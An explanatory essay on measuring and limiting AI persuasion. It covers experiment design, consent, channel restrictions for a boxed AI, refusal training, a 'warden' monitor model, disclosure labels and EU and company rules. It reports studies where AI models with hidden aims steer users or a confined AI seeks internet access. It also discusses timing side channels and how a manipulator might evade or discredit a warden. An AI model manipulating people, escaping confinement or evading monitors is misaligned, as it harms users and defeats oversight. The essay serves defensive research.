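If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment on 1,000 separate people has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 4.4 points. With 20 audiences of 50 people, the shift would have to be about 8.2 points for the same chance of detection, which is as large as many effects of AI conversation. An experiment on audiences of 50 would need 69 audiences, or 3,450 people, to be as sensitive as the one on 1,000 separate people.

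Researchers would need more audiences, because making each one bigger wouldn't help much. With the same correlation, 20 audiences can never give more information than 20 / 0.05 = 400 people tested separately, even if each audience filled a stadium. A successful spectacle may also raise the correlation, because part of its purpose is to make people react together. At a correlation of 0.2, the same 1,000 people would give only as much information as 93 tested separately. Researchers who planned the experiment using a correlation from ordinary surveys could easily make it too small.

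Testers would also need to ask people what they believe their neighbours think of the closure, as well as what they think of it themselves, and then count how many turn up to a real meeting. To find out whether the play works through common knowledge, testers could show a recording to three groups: one at home with no mention of other viewers, one at home after being told that the whole village is watching, and one together in the hall. If only the last two groups turn up to the meeting in large numbers, the play's effect depends on people knowing that others have seen it.

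Some spectacles are too big to test with a control group. When the whole internet was watching Moltbook, there was in effect one audience, and nobody could compare it with a similar world without Moltbook.

### Consent and the worst cases

Many of these experiments work only if participants don't know their true purpose. DeepMind told people they were testing an investment or health platform, and invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. It barred participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't look up the campaign groups and find that none existed. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it.

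Moore and colleagues got participants' consent, warned them that the topics might be contentious and let them stop at any time, but told them only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. This was a compromise, because participants consented without knowing everything they were consenting to. The Zurich researchers who ran their experiment on Reddit did not ask for consent.

Inventing a topic limits the harm if a participant still holds a false belief after the debriefing. For example, they can't buy a supplement that doesn't exist. But DeepMind invented only some of its material. The policies were real, and included police use of facial recognition and work requirements for Americans on public health insurance, so a participant who left with a new opinion might vote based on it. The AI's attempts to make people doubt their usual sources of information could also have effects beyond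 the topic of the conversation.

A quiz can show that Maria has understood that the funds were fake, but not that she has gone back to her earlier view of risky investments. To check that, researchers would have to ask for her view again after the debriefing and some weeks later, and compare her group with people nobody had tried to persuade. A small follow-up might find no significant difference even if the groups still differed, so researchers could decide beforehand that a remaining gap of up to, say, 2 points is harmless, and then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If it doesn't, they should contact the participants again. A correction can also go too far, as when the second AI in one of the conspiracy experiments left people more sceptical than they were at the start.

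These protections are right, but they also prevent researchers from testing the cases that matter most. Akbulut and colleagues note that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so their participants could lose no more than a small bonus. No researcher may spend a year making a lonely person dependent on a chatbot to see whether it can then persuade him to give up his savings. King says that DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, and thinks people might be more susceptible to this kind of manipulation.

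People might also be harder to manipulate outside the laboratory. A participant who learned about two supplements five minutes ago has little reason to defend her choice between them, but she would probably fight much harder for her religion. We therefore can't account for the cases the experiments leave out by simply adjusting the results upward.

Researchers can get a little closer by testing influence that people want. An AI could spend months helping volunteers who have asked to drink less or to become more patient with their children, while a control group waits its turn. This would show how far long contact can change a person's habits and priorities, though people who want to change are easier to influence. Simulated listeners need no protection, so researchers can give a model much harsher instructions in these tests. But if a simulated listener gives in when the model repeats a sentence,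 that doesn't show how the same model would affect a frightened person who trusts it.

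## Ways to limit an AI's influence

Researchers can't safely test the worst cases, so anyone who wants to limit an AI's influence has to act without knowing how strong that influence could become. They can restrict how much the AI sends or what it may say, help the listener, or make rules for the companies that build and use it. Most of these limits also weaken honest persuasion, and each barely affects some kinds of influence.

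### Narrowing the channel

The forum post *AI box question* starts from the belief that a superintelligence could make a person do anything through a text terminal. It suggests letting the person type whatever they like but limiting the AI's replies to a short list, such as "Yes", "No", "Maybe" and "The first option".

Information theory shows how much this takes away. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. A choice among five answers therefore carries

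log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits

and ten such choices carry 23 bits, enough to pick out one of about 10 million sequences of answers. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against debaters averaged 294 words per reply, or about 1,760 characters if each word and its space take up six.

| What the AI sends | Approximate bits |
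|---|---|
| One choice among five answers | 2.3 |
| Ten such choices | 23 |
| One reply of 55 words | 330 |
| One reply of 294 words | 1,760 |
| A whole conversation, with 1,900 words from the AI | 11,400 |

An AI limited to 23 bits can't tell Maria a story, invent an accident or raise an argument that isn't on her list. But bits measure how many different messages the AI could send, not how much each one matters. If Maria trusts the AI and asks whether the street is dangerous, a false "yes" may settle her vote. A gatekeeper who asks a confined AI whether it is safe to release has the same problem.

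The AI must also control only its choice from the list. If it can decide when to answer, and the listener can tell 60 delays apart, each answer carries another log₂ 60 = 5.9 bits, more than the answer itself does. Sending every reply after the same delay would prevent this.

The restriction makes the AI much less useful. A one-page plan has about 3,000 characters, so an AI would need about 1,300 choices among five answers to convey it. It could pick the strongest of an engineer's five designs, but not propose a sixth. One person who replied to the forum post doubted that anyone could save the world with so little access. They also pointed out that developers need much more than a few answers to build and debug an AI, and that others might steal it and run it without the restriction.

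Caps on length and speed leave the AI far more useful. An AI held to human length and speed lost its whole lead over coached debaters, so this is one of the few channel limits with direct evidence behind it. But the capped AI still sent about 350 words per conversation, or 2,100 bits, and was as persuasive as an expert. Such a cap would not make millions of copies harmless, and it would shorten honest explanations as much as dishonest ones.

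Limiting people to short sessions should reduce the influence of long relationships, but the effects of short sessions can add up. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people talked with the chatbot for only five to ten minutes each weekday, and those who had a warm version still grew sadder about saying goodbye and more inclined to think AI conscious. A limit of ten minutes a day wouldn't have prevented these changes. It would probably do little to limit persuasion by argument either, because people who changed their minds in conversations with GPT-5 mostly did so early on. Limiting the number of days might help more, but nobody seems to have tested it.

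All these limits become less effective once an AI has many users and tools. If a billion people each ask it one question a day with five possible answers, it sends 2.3 billion bits a day, and a slight bias about which party would run the economy better reaches all of them. If it can also send emails, publish software or open accounts, a cap on what it writes in the chat window doesn't limit what it writes elsewhere. In another reply to the forum post, a commenter questioned whether boxing was still a live debate, since people were eager to give AI full access to the web.

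### Restricting what the AI may say

A rule about what an AI may say can apply to every conversation and every tool at once. The simplest is the instruction to be accurate, which made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at arguing against them. An AI can still follow this instruction and mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

A company can also train a model to refuse. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it declined outright in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. A refusal leaves people's beliefs unchanged, and they may ask another model. A counter-argument can change their minds, but then the AI is persuading them of something its user didn't ask for, because its developer trained it to. The outcome was good here because nearly all the theories were false. Hackenburg and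 colleagues point out that developers could tilt other disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had access to the same models.

Such training can also be undone. Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been trained away, and anyone who can retrain a model could try the same. Refusals therefore restrain ordinary users of commercial chatbots more than they restrain a government or a well-funded campaign with its own model.

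Companies could train models to avoid manipulative methods such as guilt and false urgency. This would be worth doing because it would reduce process harm, even if the models changed just as many minds. But models are usually also trained on users' approval, which can work against this by rewarding flattery.

### A second model that warns the listener

Another approach gives the user an adviser without restricting the AI. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a "warden", a second model that reads the conversation and sends the user warnings that the first AI can't see. The warden can't block or change anything.

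The researchers recruited 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with the help of an AI, Gemini 3 Flash. In two of the decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden aim that went against the person's interests. In the other two it gave honest help. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the one it was watching.

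People made the decision the AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Nobody made these decisions without an AI, so both figures include an unknown number of people who would have chosen that option anyway.

| Decision | The AI's hidden aim | Drop in its success with a warden, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with high fees for the broker | 45 |
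| Setting up a website with a coding assistant | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 |
| Picking a business plan to present | A risky plan that would probably pay less | 38 |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 (could be chance) |

In one investment conversation, the warden warned that the adviser was playing down expected returns and told the participant to stick to their own calculations. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer. Across all four tasks, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision when the AI was honest. Some of this caution did no harm. For example, people who wouldn't give the coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it the file it needed.

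False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If a share p of conversations are manipulative, and a wrongly rejected piece of good advice is as bad as a successful manipulation, the warden does more good than harm only when

35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 20%. If being manipulated is ten times as bad, 2.4% is enough. Either share is probably far higher than in everyday use of a chatbot. A warden therefore makes most sense where the stakes are high or the other side has an obvious motive, as with a salesman's AI or a confined AI asking for its freedom.

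Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations on 14 decisions, with a language model playing the user. In one of the 14, a confined AI tries to persuade its operator to give it unrestricted internet access, much as in the AI-box experiment. Across all 14, the manipulating AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for people who have to guard an AI more capable than their own tools. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did. The manipulating AI also had no instructions for dealing with a warden. One that knew about the warden might word its messages to avoid a warning, or try to discredit the warden.

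In the simulations, a warden that explained what was wrong reduced the manipulator's success by 23 points more than one that only sent an alert. Similarly, in the fake psychic shows, knowing how the tricks worked protected students better than being told the performer was a magician.

The warden's instructions are to look for pressure, suspicious claims and attempts to bypass procedures, so it might not flag an AI that calmly told Maria that collisions had doubled. A warden that saw one conversation at a time would also miss a change that took a year. One that saw everything would know a lot about her and could influence her too. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on the user's own device for privacy, but she would still have to trust whoever trained it.

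### Telling people what they are dealing with

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking with an AI. Such a notice is easy to add, but there is good evidence that it does little to make an AI's arguments less persuasive. In an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it.

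In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations the week before the EU rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a persuasive chatbot. One group got no notice. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim.

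| What people saw | Average change towards the chatbot's side, in points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew that they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, including the group without a label. Nearly 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing one. The people who saw the aim and instructions did learn something new. They argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, though they weren't noticeably angrier.

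This is the best evidence so far that disclosure can work, but the third group's notice disclosed several things at once, including that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim. Learning that would make most people suspicious, so an honest campaign might lose less of its influence by disclosing. The researchers also chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade, and the notice might work less well once people had seen it many times. In ordinary life, some people would read the notice and never start the conversation, which would reduce the campaign's influence further. A notice is also only as reliable as the company that writes it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political adverts, which require the sponsor's name but don't cover chatbots.

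Knowing the aim may also make people discount true claims as much as false ones. The experiment measured how much people's views changed, not whether those views became more accurate. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would presumably have to publish its aim too, and might persuade fewer people as a result.

Even a plain AI label could matter much more against a fake crowd than against an argument. In the school protest example, reliable labels on the AI's 40 accounts would have left too few genuine pledges for anyone to turn up. The pledges counted as evidence only if real people made them, whereas an argument about traffic is equally good whoever makes it. But someone who fakes a crowd won't label it voluntarily, so this protection depends on websites checking who opens an account.

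EU law now requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-made pictures, video and sound. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to do this. A mark can be a hidden pattern in the picture or a signed record attached to the file, though a screenshot often loses the record.

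Incomplete marking could make the remaining fakes more convincing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 videos are fabricated and 180 of those carry a mark. Only 20 of the 820 unmarked videos are fake, or 2.4%, compared with 20% of all the videos. Viewers would be right to trust unmarked videos more than before, and anyone who avoided the mark would benefit from that trust. Marks also don't apply to a genuine video of a rare event or to a play with real actors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't show whether labels help in social media feeds, where people may not otherwise know who made something.

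### Laws and company policies

The EU's AI Act goes beyond labels. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, starting with harmful manipulation and deception. That ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities began enforcing it in August 2026. The European Parliament approved amendments to simplify the law in June 2026, but its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the main provisions as unchanged.

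The ban's requirement of significant harm protects ordinary advertising and argument but leaves a gap. An AI that manipulated a lonely man into giving up his savings would probably break the law. One that used selected facts to turn Maria against cars probably would not, even if it did the same to everyone in town. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

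Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. They must address several risks of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It also enforces the ban on manipulation when one company makes both the model and the product, or when the AI is part of a very large platform. If a small firm builds a campaign chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority is usually responsible. EUbusiness notes that enforcement then depends on governments appointing those authorities and giving them enough resources.

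Companies have their own policies, and two of the largest disagree about persuasion. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a point at which a model needs extra safeguards. The level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The definition doesn't say how large a change counts as substantial. In March 2026 the company still called the level "exploratory".

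The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the level and lists it under misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model. An AI that manipulated people for its own ends, like the one in the AI-box experiment, fits better under the framework's separate heading for misalignment. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version overall but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

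In April 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. The framework is the policy that sets out which dangers OpenAI must test for before releasing a model. The revised version focuses on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It planned to address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

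This has some merit, because the harm from persuasion is usually gradual and spread over many people, and a policy designed for catastrophes suits it badly. But investigating misuse after release finds only what somebody notices. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. Cybersecurity problems prompted the revision, so it gives no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

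A company's formal policy can be a poor guide to how its models behave. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion by the time it released GPT-5.2, which mostly wouldn't promote conspiracy theories. Google had started tracking it, yet Gemini 3 Pro promoted them in 88% of conversations when told to. These results come from one test on one kind of topic, but they are a good reason to check models' behavior as well as companies' policies.

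### Limits that leave good arguments alone

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described four ways to protect society, in *Risks from AI persuasion*:

- avoid building very persuasive AI, or limit the time people spend with it
- learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, and ban or label the manipulative ones
- build AI filters that people can use to screen what they read and watch
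- give people other help, such as training in critical thinking or ways to check that they are talking with a human

Barnes thought the first would be hard because everyone was so excited about building powerful AI, and she doubted that the last would keep up as AI improved. She was most hopeful about the middle two. Later evidence mostly supports her, because a warden, which is a kind of filter, worked well, while knowing that the speaker was an AI made little difference. She also thought timing mattered. If people came to trust truthful systems early, those systems could protect them, but once persuasive AI was common, whoever controlled it could take over any scheme for guaranteeing the truth.

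She advised AI companies to prohibit persuasive uses of their products and not to train models on simple customer feedback, because it is easier to train a model to persuade than to explain correctly. A company can train a model to persuade by asking people whether they were persuaded, but it needs experts to check whether explanations are good. A commenter thought this difference in difficulty was greatest in philosophy, where anyone can say whether an argument convinced them but we have little idea what makes one correct. Much the same is true of the question of how far Maria should put safety before freedom.

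Someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, and several obvious rules would forbid good arguments. A limit on how far an AI may change people's beliefs would restrict true and false arguments equally, because GPT-4o shifted belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points in either direction. A ban on frightening people would stop a medical chatbot from telling a smoker the risks. A duty to give both sides equal time would help people who think the government is spraying chemtrails. Barnes worried that even a careful attempt to ensure truthfulness could lock in existing biases and assumptions. She also doubted that Facebook's fact-checking had helped, partly because it had wrongly treated some posts as conspiracy theories, including posts suggesting that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

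A fairer way to judge a limit is to compare how much it weakens bad and good persuasion. The accuracy instruction does well by this measure. It reduced GPT-4o's effect by about 60% when the model argued for conspiracy theories and by about 15% when it argued against them, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. The warden also did well, reducing bad persuasion by 35 points and good persuasion by 8.6. Nobody has made this comparison for slower replies or for disclosing the AI's aim, though both would be easy to test with quiz questions.

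The comparison works only in cases where people agree on the right answer. In a dispute like the one over Maria's street, a rule can reasonably require only that the AI's claims are true, that Maria knows who is paying for them, and that the drivers have a fair chance to reply.

The last table shows where each limit is likely to help. Entries with an asterisk are based on experiments with people, and the others are judgements drawn from how each kind of influence works.

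| Limit | Argument | Selected truth | Spectacle | Long relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a short list | Strong | Strong, though one slanted answer can mislead | Strong, if the AI has no other outlet | Strong |
| Human length and speed | Removes the lead over experts* | Some, as there is room for fewer facts | Little | Little |
| Short sessions | Little | Little | None | Little, if they happen daily* |
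| Accuracy rule | Strong against false claims* | Little* | Some, against fabricated evidence | Little |
| Refusals and training | Strong on the topics they cover* | Some | Some, if the AI also refuses to run fake accounts | Some, if training reduces flattery |
| Warden | Strong against pressure* | Little | Little | Little, unless it follows months of conversation |
| Label identifying the AI | None* | None | Strong against fake crowds, if reliable | Little |
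| Disclosure of aim and instructions | About half* | Some | Some | Unknown |
| Provenance marks | None | None | Some, against fabricated media | None |
| EU ban on manipulation | Only where serious harm is likely | Only where serious harm is likely | Only where serious harm is likely | Some, where an AI exploits a dependent user |
| Company thresholds | Only for very capable models | Only if tests look for it | Little, while tests use only text | Little, while tests are short |
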